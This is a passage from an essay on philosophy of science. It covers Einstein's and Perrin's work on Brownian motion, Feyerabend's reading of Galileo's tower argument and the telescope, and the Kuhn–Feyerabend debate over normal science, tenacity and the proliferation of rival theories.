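Einstein then used the kinetic theory. On this theory a suspended particle differs from a dissolved molecule only in size, so suspended particles must exert an osmotic pressure just as dissolved molecules do. The pressure is nRT/N, where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. In equilibrium, the slope of this pressure balances the force on the particles in each unit of volume:

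nK = (RT/N) dn/dx

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the force, the concentration and its slope, and leaves:

D = RT/(6πηaN)

Einstein still had to connect D with the path of a single particle. He divided time into intervals of length τ, short enough to be unobservable but long enough for a particle's movements in successive intervals to be independent. In each interval the particle moves some distance Δ, and it is as likely to move left as right. The movements therefore cancel on average, but their squares add up, so after a time t the average squared distance from the start is t/τ times the average of Δ². Einstein showed that a crowd of such particles spreads out by the ordinary law of diffusion, with D equal to the average of Δ² divided by 2τ. It follows that, along any one direction:

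mean squared displacement = 2Dt

Einstein worked out an example for a particle one micrometre across (a = 0.5 micrometres) in water at 17°C. He took N to be 6 × 10²³ and the viscosity of water to be 0.00135 pascal-seconds, which makes D about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. The square root of 2Dt is then 0.8 micrometres for one second and about 6 micrometres for a minute. His value for the viscosity was rather high for that temperature, and the modern value gives about 0.9 micrometres for one second and 7 for a minute.

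The particle's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the time, so after a minute it is only about eight times as far away as after a second. An observer with an ordinary microscope therefore cannot find its speed. Dividing distance by time gives 0.8 micrometres per second over one second and 0.1 over a minute, while the kinetic theory implies a true speed of several thousand. Without Einstein's analysis, the observer could easily have concluded that the kinetic theory was badly wrong. Sirtes and Oberheim mention attempts in 1900 and 1908 to show that the theory could not explain the motion.

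Jean Perrin and his students in Paris tested Einstein's predictions between 1908 and 1911. They prepared grains of plant resin of nearly equal size, marked a grain's position under the microscope at regular intervals, and averaged the squares of its displacements. They knew the temperature, the viscosity, the size of the grains and the time, so they could solve the formula for N. Grains of different sizes in different liquids gave roughly the same answer. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin reported a value of about 6.9 × 10²³ from displacements, 6.5 × 10²³ from the rotation of larger grains, and 6.8 × 10²³ from the way grains thin out with height. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so his figures were 8 to 15 per cent too high, but they agreed well with one another and with estimates from quite different phenomena, such as radioactivity.

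Perrin's results supported the auxiliary assumption in a way that a search for outside causes could not. If light or currents had been pushing the grains, their displacements would have matched a formula containing the temperature and the number of molecules in a mole only by a remarkable coincidence. Physicists therefore had strong reason to believe that the energy came from the heat of the liquid, which meant that the strict second law was false. Einstein had said in 1905 that if observers found the motion he predicted, classical thermodynamics would not hold exactly even for bodies visible under a microscope, and that if the prediction failed, this would count heavily against the kinetic theory.

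The main opponents of the kinetic theory were the energeticists, who took matter to be continuous and thought physics should avoid hypotheses about atoms. The two schools used basic terms differently. For example, a single molecule can have a temperature in the kinetic theory, which makes no sense in classical thermodynamics. But both schools could agree about where a grain was and how much time had passed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case became Feyerabend's model of how scientists can test incommensurable theories against each other. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading energeticist, came to accept that classical thermodynamics was valid only within limits. The physicist Leonard Ornstein suggested restricting it to large systems, where fluctuations rarely matter, and some modern textbooks do so.

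### Whether anyone saw the conflict without a rival

Some physicists had noticed the conflict well before 1905. In 1888 the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy reported that none of the outside influences he had tested affected the motion, and concluded that the motion contradicted the second law. Henri Poincaré presented Gouy's experiments to a congress in St Louis in 1904, but added that the principles of thermodynamics might still "come forth from the combat victorious and intact".

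Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, used this history against Feyerabend. Laymon agreed that it was hard to justify a correct and relevant description of the motion, since the available observations did not settle which description was right. But he argued that justifying a description that directly refuted thermodynamics did not require a rival theory, and that scientists at the time did not think it did. His main evidence was Gouy's experiments. He gave rivals a smaller role, in that a rival's success can make the refuting description more likely to be correct.

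Couvalis (1988) defended Feyerabend in *Discussion: Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, arguing that nobody had refuted the second law before physicists confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and that nobody could have done so unless some rival theory had made remarkable predictions that turned out to be true. Gouy's experiments could rule out only the causes he had thought of, so an unknown source of energy might still have caused the motion. Sirtes and Oberheim point out that Gouy reached his conclusion seven years before Röntgen discovered X-rays, so he could not have considered them as a possible cause.

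Couvalis seems right about how much Gouy had established. Sirtes and Oberheim report that even after Gouy's work, the most widely accepted explanation was still Sigmund Exner's, that heat or light sets up small currents in the liquid, which is compatible with the second law. Other physicists proposed surface tension or electrical forces. These physicists were being reasonable, because the second law had succeeded nearly everywhere else and Gouy could not say how much motion the heat of the liquid ought to produce. Mayo (1986) reached a conclusion that fits this in a debate about inferring hidden causes from experiments. She argued that in cases such as Perrin's, scientists can infer the cause only by also inferring theoretical laws about how it produces its effects.

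Sirtes and Oberheim also make the stronger claim that Gouy could not have had his insight without the rival theory. Gouy was a fervent atomist, and even Laymon had admitted that he used models like Maxwell's. Nobody had drawn Gouy's conclusion in the sixty years since Brown, and it became plausible only after Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory of gases. This is good evidence that the kinetic theory led Gouy to his conclusion, but weaker evidence that nobody could have reached it otherwise. The basic reasoning relies only on friction and the absence of an outside source of energy, so someone who had never heard of molecules could have followed it.

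### Impossible or only later

Feyerabend was more careful about this than some of his defenders. In *Against Method* he wrote that we do not know whether physicists without the kinetic theory could have discovered that Brownian motion was relevant to the second law. He guessed that they would have treated it as an oddity, as they had treated the strange effects that the Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft reported. But when he asked whether they could have shown that the motion refutes the law, he answered "simply — No".

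The guess is plausible, since physicists did leave Brownian motion alone for decades. Whether the "No" is right depends on what counts as showing a refutation. If physicists had to measure the heat that a particle takes from the water, Feyerabend was right about the means available in 1900. But scientists often accept a refutation without such a measurement, once they have eliminated the other explanations they can think of. Physicists with no kinetic theory could have continued Gouy's work, sealing samples away for years and shielding them from each newly discovered kind of radiation. Explanations that relied on outside causes would have become less credible each time the motion continued.

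Better instruments would probably have produced further cases. In the 1920s J. B. Johnson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found that heat in an electrical conductor causes a faint noise, which limits how weak a signal an amplifier can usefully pick up. Engineers would have encountered this noise whether or not they believed in molecules. Similar disturbances in grains and wires, with no outside cause anyone could find, would have been hard to ignore indefinitely.

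Physicists working with classical thermodynamics alone would therefore probably have found the refutation later, rather than never, though nobody can say how much later. They would also have been less sure of it, because classical thermodynamics gave them no predicted displacement to compare with the measured one. In this respect Brownian motion was a harder case than Mercury.

This weaker conclusion is still a problem for Kuhn, because he defended normal science on the grounds that it exposes a paradigm's faults especially well, and a long delay counts against that. Sirtes and Oberheim think one such case is enough to show that his account is incorrect. The case does refute the claim that the anomalies behind revolutions always come from failed puzzle-solving within the paradigm. But Kuhn could reply that it does not show how often this happens, or whether developing rivals usually achieves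 more than researchers would have achieved by working on the accepted theory.

Feyerabend expected the same thing to happen in quantum mechanics. In 1962 he cited a suggestion by Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier that physicists could refute the theory's uncertainties only with a wider theory that contradicted the orthodox view. He warned that insisting on consistency with that view might protect the uncertainties from refutation for ever. Bohm's rival theory helped prompt the work of John Bell, who in 1964 derived a limit on the correlations that any theory without influences between distant particles could allow. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond the limit, and experiments since the 1970s have found them. A rival can therefore also increase what scientists know about the accepted theory by providing a severe test that it passes.

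The Brownian case supports the 1962 version of the principle much better than the later ones. The kinetic theory already explained the pressure and diffusion of gases, and it was exact enough for Einstein to derive a numerical prediction from it. Nobody invented it to contradict the accepted theory, and one of its founders, Rudolf Clausius, also gave the second law one of its standard forms. The case is a good reason to let people develop such a rival while the accepted theory is still doing well. But it gives little reason to expect the same help from rivals that make no definite predictions, which include most of the myths that *Against Method* recommends.

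## How old assumptions enter the evidence: Galileo and the falling stone

The kinetic theory gave physicists a new fact against an accepted theory, but Feyerabend (1975) built much of *Against Method* around a case in which a familiar fact seemed to refute a new theory. He argued that this can happen because people describe what they see in words that already assume the accepted theory, so a rival conflicts with the evidence even if the rival is right.

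Galileo defends Copernicus in the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), which has three speakers. Salviati argues for Copernicus, Simplicio argues for Aristotle, and Sagredo is an intelligent layman.

### The stone and the tower

A stone dropped from the top of a tower lands at its foot. Opponents of Copernicus took this as proof that the Earth does not turn, an argument with versions going back to Aristotle and Ptolemy. If the Earth turned once a day, the ground in northern Italy would move east at more than 300 metres a second. A stone takes a little over three seconds to fall fifty metres, so by this argument it should land about a kilometre west of the tower. Galileo himself had presented the argument in an early treatise on astronomy, where he also claimed that a stone falling from the mast of a fast ship lands nearer the stern.

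In the *Dialogue*, Galileo agreed that everyone sees the stone fall straight down. Feyerabend pointed out that this contradicts Copernicus only if "falls straight down" describes the stone's real path through space. If the Earth turns, the real path combines the fall with the Earth's motion and is a long slanting line. People in the seventeenth century normally took the motion they saw to be the real motion, though they knew of exceptions. The moon seems to glide over the roofs at the same pace as someone walking along a street at night, but they knew by reasoning that it does not. Nobody treated the falling stone as another exception, because it seemed absurd that a person could watch a stone cross a kilometre in three seconds without noticing its sideways motion.

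Feyerabend called such assumptions natural interpretations. They are ideas that follow so closely on a sensation that people can hardly separate the two, and so report them as part of what they saw. Francis Bacon had hoped to remove all such ideas before research began. Feyerabend thought this was impossible, since a person without any natural interpretations would be completely disoriented. People also cannot list their own and check them one by one, because they will be using some of them to do the checking.

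Feyerabend's solution was to start from the theory that the evidence seems to refute. A Copernican asserts that the Earth moves, then asks what else would have to be different for the stone to land where it does. Answering that question exposes the assumption. Feyerabend called this counterinduction, the method his "counterrule" recommends. His reason for it was that "prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis". He also thought that contradicting observations needed no special excuse, because no interesting theory agrees with all the known facts in its field.

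### Shared motion

Galileo replaced the old assumption with the idea that people notice only the motion an object does not share with them. Sagredo imagines a pen that leaves a mark throughout a voyage from Venice to the Syrian port of Alexandretta. The mark would be one long, nearly smooth curve. But an artist who had spent the voyage drawing with that pen would have a sheet full of landscapes and buildings, just as if the ship had stood still, because the paper shared the ship's motion but not the movements of his fingers. Salviati adds that a passenger looking at a point on the sail yard never has to move his eyes to follow it. He then asks Simplicio to think of the tower, the stone and the observer in the same way.

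This explains why the stone would appear to fall straight down on a moving Earth, but not why it keeps up with the tower. The Aristotelians held that a body does not keep moving sideways by itself, so the stone would lose the tower's motion once released. Galileo instead held that a body moving without friction on a sphere around the Earth's centre will keep circling at the same rate for ever. When Simplicio asks whether Salviati has made even one test, Salviati replies that he is sure of the result without any experiment. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo had neither experiment nor an established theory behind his principle. The principle was also false, since it fits neither Kepler's ellipses nor the smaller circles that Copernicus still used for the planets.

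Only the first of the two assumptions was really hidden. Both sides could agree that the stone landed at the foot of the tower without saying anything about its real path. The landing place became evidence against Copernicus only through the second assumption, the principle about bodies left to themselves, which Aristotle's physics stated openly. Anyone could have tested that principle on a ship. Pierre Gassendi did so in 1640, when he had stones dropped from the mast of a moving galley off Marseille and they landed at the foot of the mast. The strongest form of the tower argument therefore depended on an ordinary auxiliary assumption.

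But the assumption had gone without a decisive test for a very long time. Hardly anyone had a reason to question it until people took the motion of the Earth seriously. An assumption can count heavily against a rival theory even when people are aware of it, if nobody sees much point in testing it.

In 1679 Newton suggested that a stone dropped from a tower should land slightly to the east, because the top of the tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the foot and so moves a little faster. For a fifty-metre tower in Italy the shift is about half a centimetre. Aristotelians, who believed the Earth was at rest, had no reason to look for it. Giovanni Battista Guglielmini dropped balls from a tower in Bologna in the 1790s and found an eastward shift, though his measurements were rough. The falling stone had been used as evidence against the Earth's rotation, but more precise observation made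 it evidence for rotation.

### The telescope before its theory

Feyerabend argued more generally that a new theory may conflict with observation early on only because its supporting sciences have not caught up with it. Sciences such as optics and mechanics supply a theory's auxiliary assumptions, and they may have developed alongside the old theory. A proper test of Copernicus's theory needed an account of how the air affects light, how the eye and the telescope work, and how the Earth's motion affects bodies on its surface. None of this existed in 1543, and some of it took centuries to work out.

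The planets were Galileo's own example of such a clash. If Copernicus was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large when it is nearest to the Earth as when it is farthest away. Galileo put the visible difference at four or five times. The apparent size of Venus should vary almost fortyfold, yet it hardly seemed to change. Galileo said he could not get over his amazement that Copernicus had held to his theory anyway.

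The planets seen through the telescope changed as Copernicus's theory required, but Feyerabend argued that Galileo had no good theoretical reason to trust what the telescope showed in the sky. People could check it on the ground. In April 1611 Galileo's guests stood on a hill in Rome and read an inscription on the Lateran, some two miles off. They could not check its view of Jupiter by going there. When Galileo showed the instrument to more than twenty professors in Bologna in April 1610, one witness reported that it worked wonderfully on earthly things but showed some fixed stars double. It also enlarged the moon and planets but scarcely enlarged the stars.

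Kepler had the best theory of optics at the time, and Feyerabend claimed that anyone with a magnifying glass could refute it. Kepler held that the eye locates an object by tracing the incoming rays straight back to where they meet. If an object lies at the focus of a lens, the rays leave the lens parallel, so the object should look infinitely far away. But people see it at about its real distance. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo had used two refuted ideas, that the Earth moves and that the telescope shows the sky accurately, to support each other.

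This is too severe on Galileo. Kepler's rule was wrong about how far away things look, but that has no bearing on whether Jupiter has moons. Kepler's *Dioptrice* of 1611 explained well enough how a pair of lenses can give a sharp, enlarged image. The conflict with the naked eye was also weaker than Galileo thought. Feyerabend himself gives the true variation in Mars's brightness as four magnitudes, a factor of about forty. Better estimates by eye would have removed most of the conflict without any telescope.

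Venus is the better example for Feyerabend. It shines by reflected sunlight, and when it is closest to the Earth, most of its lit side faces away from us. Its larger apparent size then roughly makes up for the lost light. Astronomers who expected a nearby Venus to be far brighter had in effect assumed that it always shows a full disc, and they could not see its phases with the naked eye. Galileo saw them through his telescope in 1610.

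Even so, a lag in the supporting sciences is a dangerous excuse, because the defender of any failed theory can claim that the missing science will arrive one day. Feyerabend accepted this. He wrote that a new cosmology has to survive for a time on propaganda and the enthusiasm of its followers, and that nobody could have known beforehand which of the many views around would prove worth that support. But the Copernicans were in a better position than that suggests, because they could say which assumption they rejected. People could then test whether they were right by dropping a stone from a ship's mast or by using a better instrument. A defender who cannot name the faulty assumption has a much weaker case for being given more time.

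### Objections to the history and to the argument

Historians and philosophers attacked this account almost at once. In 1973 Peter Machamer, an American philosopher and historian of science, disputed Feyerabend's history of the episode in detail and held that Galileo had better reasons than Feyerabend allowed. Ernan McMullin, an Irish philosopher of science, had already asked in 1971 for more evidence that Galileo cheated as well as argued. Alan Chalmers later objected that Galileo's real contribution to science lies in the *Two New Sciences* (1638), a work on mechanics, and that any propaganda in the *Dialogue* did not affect that contribution. Feyerabend answered that the later book does not deal with the change to Copernicus and so could not show how Galileo brought it about. T. H. Whitaker complained in 1980 that Feyerabend had been unfair to Galileo's skill as an observer of the moon.

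These criticisms mostly concern Galileo's conduct. If they are right, Galileo was more honest, or a better observer, than *Against Method* claims. The tower argument would still have depended on assumptions that the idea of a moving Earth called into question.

On McMullin's reading, Galileo reasoned that his opponents already treated motion on a ship as relative, and so could not consistently treat motion on the Earth differently. That argument would have needed no tricks. Feyerabend replied that ordinary people had two ideas of motion, one for boats and coaches and another for objects in large, stable surroundings, such as a deer running past a hunter. Using the first on a boat did not commit them to using it for a stone falling from a tower. Feyerabend was right that logic alone did not require people to extend the idea from ships to the Earth, but doing so was reasonable, and he conceded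 that the relativity of seen motion was a commonplace of medieval optics. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme, a French scholar and later a bishop, had used a moving ship to argue that experience could not show whether the Earth or the heavens turned.

McMullin also argued that no theory of vision was needed here, because the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus kept regular periods, which strongly suggested that the lenses had not produced them. Feyerabend answered that rainbows and haloes are also regular, and that everyone sees them. But a rainbow moves with the observer, while each of the four moons circled Jupiter on its own schedule, whoever was looking. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome had accepted the moons as real by December 1610, and in 1612 Galileo published periods very close to the modern figures. People can learn to trust an instrument by comparing results long before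 they have a full theory of it.

The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but did not prove Copernicus right, because they fit the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe equally well. In that system the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

Feyerabend's general defence against the historians was that even if his story of Galileo turned out to be a fairy-tale, it would still show that following the rules of reason could prevent progress. This is true, but the possibility alone is a weak basis for advice. Somebody deciding how a field should work needs to know how often its evidence misleads in this way, and an invented case cannot show that.

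### When the data carry the theory

Scientists who share one framework have little reason to examine the words they use to record their results. Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", a name that assumed the phlogiston theory, so a report written in those words could hardly count against it. Kuhn would have agreed with much of this, since he too thought that a paradigm shapes what scientists see. But his account of how paradigms change depends on precise expectations that observations can contradict, and an assumption built into the description of the data may never lead to such a contradiction.

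The damage is limited because some of a field's data depend less on its theory than others. Galison, in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, argues for a history of science in which instruments, experiments and theories are each partly autonomous. In chemistry, for example, a roasted metal weighed more whatever the chemist believed about phlogiston, and Lavoisier could use weights that followers of the old theory had recorded. A field that keeps its instrument readings separate from its interpretations loses much less when the interpretations turn out to be wrong.

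Oresme's case suggests that a field may be able to find such an assumption without anyone who believes the rival theory. He worked out what people would see on a turning Earth and found that it matched what they do see, but he still maintained that the Earth stands still. Few people followed the idea up, and the tower argument was still persuasive two and a half centuries later. The old assumption became a problem that others had to answer only when someone who thought the Earth really moved challenged it.

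## Whether rivals should be present all the time

In the cases of Brownian motion and the falling stone, a rival theory helped at a particular moment. Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop rivals at all times, even when the accepted theory seems to be working well. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he tried to derive this advice from a view Kuhn already accepted, that scientists are right to stick to a theory that has run into difficulties.

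### From tenacity to proliferation

Under the principle of tenacity, scientists choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and keep it even when it runs into considerable trouble. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed a milder rule, to keep a theory until it became inconsistent with the data, but Feyerabend wanted scientists to keep it even then.

Feyerabend gave several reasons for keeping a theory that seems to conflict with the evidence. A later version of the theory may explain what an earlier one could not. Experiments can also mislead. When the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had found no sign that the Earth moves through an ether, he reported a small effect that conflicted with Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists needed about twenty-five years to explain it satisfactorily. The auxiliary sciences may also lag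 behind a new theory, as optics did in Galileo's time. Feyerabend thought that if all the evidence ever supported a single theory, people should be suspicious, even if the theory were true.

Scientists who accept these reasons can no longer give up a theory because of facts alone, since further work might always explain the facts. But they can give it up for a rival that makes the theory's difficulties stand out and provides a promising way to solve them. The principle of tenacity is to stick to the most promising theory, so if the rival is now more promising, following the principle means switching to it. Feyerabend concluded that anyone who wants paradigms to change must be prepared to develop rivals, which is the principle of proliferation. He called this a rational way to bring about a revolution, and contrasted it with sticking to a paradigm until "disgust, frustration and boredom" make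 it impossible to go on.

The argument shows that a rival has to exist by the time scientists drop the old theory, as Kuhn agreed, but not that they should have been working on rivals from the beginning. Two further points give some support to starting early. If every paradigm always has anomalies, as Kuhn said, no particular moment is obviously the right one to start. Rivals also take a long time to mature. Nearly a century and a half passed between Copernicus's book and Newton's *Principia*, and a field that waits for a crisis before it looks for alternatives may be in trouble for decades. How much weight these points deserve depends on how much time and effort the early work on rivals takes, which Feyerabend hardly discussed.

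In his letters to Kuhn, Feyerabend had made a different argument, about empirical content. Chang quotes him as saying that many tests of a theory presuppose an alternative, because they are crucial experiments between two theories. Feyerabend expected normal scientists to press nature into the theory's categories until the theory ruled out almost nothing. A revolution would then restore content to the old theory by showing where it fails, and scientists could still use it elsewhere, as astronomers use classical mechanics for the outer planets. He wanted "Revolution in Permanence" to be the battle cry of every empiricist.

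The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the decline to almost nothing is hard to find in Kuhn's best cases. After more than a century of normal science, astronomers could still use Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and that prediction could have failed. They also did not explain away Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which remained a recognized failure of the theory.

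### Three difficulties for Kuhn

Kuhn defended normal science partly by arguing that it leads to revolutions. Feyerabend replied that this is a defence only if revolutions are desirable, and that Kuhn could not say they were, because if successive paradigms are incommensurable, nobody can show that the later one is better.

This is awkward for Feyerabend as well. Later in the same essay he wholeheartedly accepted incommensurability and argued that, for some pairs of theories, it makes no sense to say that one is closer to the truth. He could then not claim that proliferation produces better theories either. Both men need an answer like the one Kuhn gave in his reply to the critics, printed in Lakatos and Musgrave. He said that a choice between theories can rest on good reasons without being provable. Scientists can compare theories for accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, although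 they may disagree about how well each theory does.

A further difficulty is how a revolution begins. Kuhn's normal scientists blame themselves when they fail to solve a puzzle, and argue about foundations only when they have to choose between competing theories. Feyerabend asked where these competitors come from if everyone has been working on one theory. He also pointed out that Kuhn had described rivals at work before the revolution. In *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that a puzzle can look like a counterexample from another viewpoint, and that Copernicus's proposal increased the crisis in the astronomy it came from. If rivals help cause crises, a field that waits for a crisis before looking for rivals may wait too long.

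Feyerabend therefore suspected that purely normal science had never existed, or at least had never lasted long or covered a large field. His example was physics in the second third of the nineteenth century, which he said had three incompatible frameworks. In the first, physicists explained things mechanically, by matter in motion, as in astronomy and the kinetic theory. The second was the phenomenological theory of heat, and the third was Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism.

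He argued that classical physics fell because these frameworks came into conflict. In Maxwell's theory, light has a single speed, whereas in Newton's mechanics any speed depends on the motion of the person measuring it. Einstein's special theory of relativity grew out of that tension. Max Planck's discovery in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, or quanta, depended on earlier work that combined mechanics, thermodynamics and the wave theory of light. Feyerabend's other example was Brownian motion. Most physicists may have taken no part in this, and he suggested that they kept working on their puzzles throughout the revolution.

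Feyerabend replaced Kuhn's alternating periods with two components that exist side by side. A large group solves puzzles, while a small "philosophical" group criticises the accepted theory and develops alternatives. Revolutions seem rare because people notice them only when the large group resists or gives way, and it may give way for poor reasons, such as the death of an influential professor. Feyerabend credited Lakatos with the idea that tenacity and proliferation are always present together, though later in the essay he attacked Lakatos's rules for choosing between theories.

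The nineteenth-century example is strong, but the general claim is hard to test. Historians can nearly always find somebody who doubted the accepted theory. Since Feyerabend held that one person can revolutionise an epoch, no number of conformists would be evidence against his claim. Watkins had made a similar objection to Kuhn's account of crises.

### Safebreakers, and what science is for

Kuhn had suggested that puzzle-solving best distinguishes science from other activities. Feyerabend replied that organised crime would then count as science. A safebreaker knows roughly what kinds of safe exist and spends his time on the peculiarities of the one in front of him. If he fails, his colleagues blame him, not the theory of electromagnetism. Feyerabend even found a counterpart to scientific revolutions in the bank robber John Dillinger, who held dress rehearsals in life-size models of banks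 he had built on his farm.

The joke raises a serious question about the aim of science. A criminal knows that he wants money and that his routine work will bring it. Feyerabend thought Kuhn had never said what scientists aim at, so readers could not judge whether normal science achieves it. This made it more pressing to settle the old question of whether Kuhn was describing science or advising scientists. In the letters that Chang examines, Feyerabend objected most emphatically that Kuhn let his preference for a single paradigm seem to follow from history instead of arguing for it.

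Popper and Watkins said less about how normal science works than about the kind of person it produces. Popper thought the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for" and wanted university teaching to train people in criticism. Watkins found normal science "rather boring and unheroic" and said that methodology should study science at its best. These complaints are largely beside Kuhn's point, because a dull activity may still be the quickest way to find out what is wrong with a theory.

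Kuhn answered the comparison with crime by limiting his claim to fields that try to explain natural phenomena in detail. If the rest of his description also fitted bank robbery, he saw no harm in that. He then listed four conditions that a field must meet before his advice applies:

- It makes concrete predictions about some range of phenomena.
- For some interesting part of that range, the predictions succeed consistently.
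- A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is hard enough to need great talent.

Ptolemy's astronomy met the test of consistent success because it always predicted the planets' positions within known limits of error. The astrology that went with it failed the test because astrologers could not say beforehand which of their predictions would come true, except those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle. Kuhn thought that once a field has a consistently successful theory, "the time for steady criticism and theory proliferation has passed".

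Feyerabend called his final argument the most important. He held that the happiness and full development of the individual are the highest values, and that people should have to suppress as few of their talents and inclinations as possible. Under proliferation and tenacity, they can follow their own ideas and develop them against criticism, and he thought science would benefit too. Kuhn replied that this was irrelevant, because explaining why an enterprise works does not mean approving of it. His reply is correct but incomplete. Kuhn's advice is for people who want knowledge to grow, and somebody who values freedom more can accept his account of science and still reject the advice. But Feyerabend also claimed that freedom and the growth of knowledge go together, which he called a "happy coincidence", and that claim needs evidence about science.

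### What Kuhn conceded

Kuhn thought the disagreement over normal science was much smaller than his critics did. He said in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection that it concerned only research strategy. Popper and his allies wanted scientists to criticize theories and invent alternatives at all times, while Kuhn wanted them to do so only on special occasions. He thought "revolutions in permanence" were impossible, because scientists have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break out of it, though he allowed that the phrase might still express an ideal.

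Kuhn also conceded a good deal. He now wrote that "most practitioners" should not deliberately look for occasions to criticise, which leaves room for a few who do. He said that most judgements that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong. If every scientist agreed with such a judgement, nobody would be left to show how the old theory could explain the anomaly after all. But if nobody took the risk of seeking another theory, there would be no revolutions. He concluded that scientists should differ in how much anomaly they tolerate. A field whose members follow this advice will often contain a few people working on alternatives while the rest see no crisis. That is close to Feyerabend's picture, but Kuhn's dissenters start from a discrepancy that troubles them, whereas Feyerabend's need not.

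Kuhn's answer about the three frameworks also narrowed his claim. He agreed with Feyerabend's description of nineteenth-century physics but denied that it counted against normal science, because different specialities had chosen different theories of matter as tools and each could do normal science with its own. Even members of a single speciality could disagree about these theories. In the first half of the century, for example, chemists all used the laws of constant and multiple proportions but disagreed about whether atoms existed.

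He added that if he were rewriting *Structure*, he would begin with scientific communities, which he now thought typically had about a hundred members. Whether an episode is normal or revolutionary would depend on the group. The discovery of oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but to most mathematical astronomers oxygen was just another gas. Historians would also find rival schools within a subject, such as the French and British electricians of the early nineteenth century.

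When the unit is this small, single-mindedness is easier to find and defend. But physics as a whole then contains many paradigms, and Feyerabend's point that physicists made progress where the frameworks collided still stands. Kuhn could reply that resolving conflicts between theories is part of normal science. He did say so, and admitted that Watkins was right that his book gave this too small a role. This reply keeps the term "normal science" by extending it to some of the work that Feyerabend wanted to protect.

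Kuhn's best counter-evidence was the origin of quantum mechanics, which followed the course his account predicts. Niels Bohr arrived at his 1913 model of the atom while working on an ordinary puzzle, how to improve a calculation of the energy charged particles lose as they pass through matter. Physicists used the model with great success until 1922, when three problems began to look insoluble: the helium atom, the way some spectral lines split in a magnetic field, and the way the bending of light depends on its colour. Work on the last two led within about three years to matrix mechanics, the first version of quantum mechanics.

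Kuhn acknowledged that the second version, wave mechanics, developed differently. Planck's quantum contradicted the rest of physics, and after 1911 most physicists learned to live with that. For more than a decade Einstein was, in Kuhn's words, "the only physicist of note" who kept looking for a consistent theory. Kuhn conceded that without this stubbornness the wave equation would not have appeared when and as it did. He added that Einstein succeeded because he could connect his discontent with technical puzzles about radiation. Einstein was looking for a rival and did not yet have one, so the case does not fit Feyerabend's view perfectly. But it shows a lone dissenter making a large difference while his colleagues solved puzzles at an extraordinary rate.

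Kuhn judged Bohm's dissent in the same way. Feyerabend reported that Kuhn had criticised Bohm for disturbing the unity of quantum theory, but Kuhn denied it. He said he shared Bohm's discontent, but thought nobody was likely to resolve the paradoxes without tying them to a concrete technical puzzle. Bohm's theory later helped prompt Bell to find a limit that experimenters could test. Kuhn was right that the dissenters needed something to measure, but Bell found it by taking seriously a rival theory that most physicists ignored.

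### Evidence or academic politics

Gillies (2024), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, defends normal science but thinks Kuhn left one objection unanswered, which Gillies calls Feyerabend's political argument. The argument starts from the social scientists who thought Kuhn was telling them to restrict criticism. Gillies imagines a field in which three incompatible theories have about equal support from the evidence, but the followers of one control the jobs, journals and grants. After some years nearly everybody accepts that theory, and the result looks just like normal science. Political consensus has existed in real sciences too, as when biologists in the Soviet Union under Stalin had to accept Trofim Lysenko's doctrines about heredity.

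Kuhn had replied that no prescription can force a field to mature, though the change is worth struggling for. Gillies finds this reply incoherent. His criticism seems harsh, because Kuhn's four conditions already exclude cases like Lysenko's, where predictions did not succeed consistently. The conditions do not help, however, when three theories are equally successful.

Gillies himself argues that scientists should believe a theory to the extent that observations confirm it. A theory is best confirmed when it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, or when it makes a very precise prediction that turns out to be correct. In his example, Siméon-Denis Poisson deduced from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light that a small round object should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow. This seemed absurd, but the spot was there. On this view, a new paradigm wins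 because the evidence for it is much better, and it is reasonable for scientists to stay with a well-confirmed paradigm because a better one is hard to find.

Gillies also argues that incommensurable theories can still be compared. Followers of Newton and Einstein mean different things by "mass", but both will accept that a slow body of ordinary size has a mass of 2.5 grams. Scientists can pair up many such statements, one in each theory's terms, and check how well each theory fits its own set. This works wherever the two groups agree on which observations to accept, as they do in most of the cases in the debate.

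His reply explains why scientists may accept a well-confirmed theory, but it does not show that they should all work on it. How well they think it is confirmed depends on which tests they have thought of. In 1900 the strict second law of thermodynamics looked as secure as anything in physics, although scientists had been observing the evidence against it under microscopes for decades. Gillies's example of a severe test also supports Feyerabend. Poisson favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles, and he derived the bright spot from Fresnel's theory because he expected it to refute that theory. In the imaginary field with three equal theories, confirmation gives no reason to prefer one of them, so it would be sensible to keep all three.

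Gillies argues that astronomy between about 1700 and 1900 was very nearly normal science. By his count, astronomers challenged Newton's theory only twice. The first challenge was Clairaut's proposal about the Moon. The second came in 1770, when Leonhard Euler concluded that Newton's forces could not explain a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained it within Newton's theory in 1787. Gillies thinks that stricter discipline would not have delayed progress, and that developing many rival theories of mechanics would have wasted effort. Clairaut's change to the formula was tiny, and he lacked the concepts that Einstein would need.

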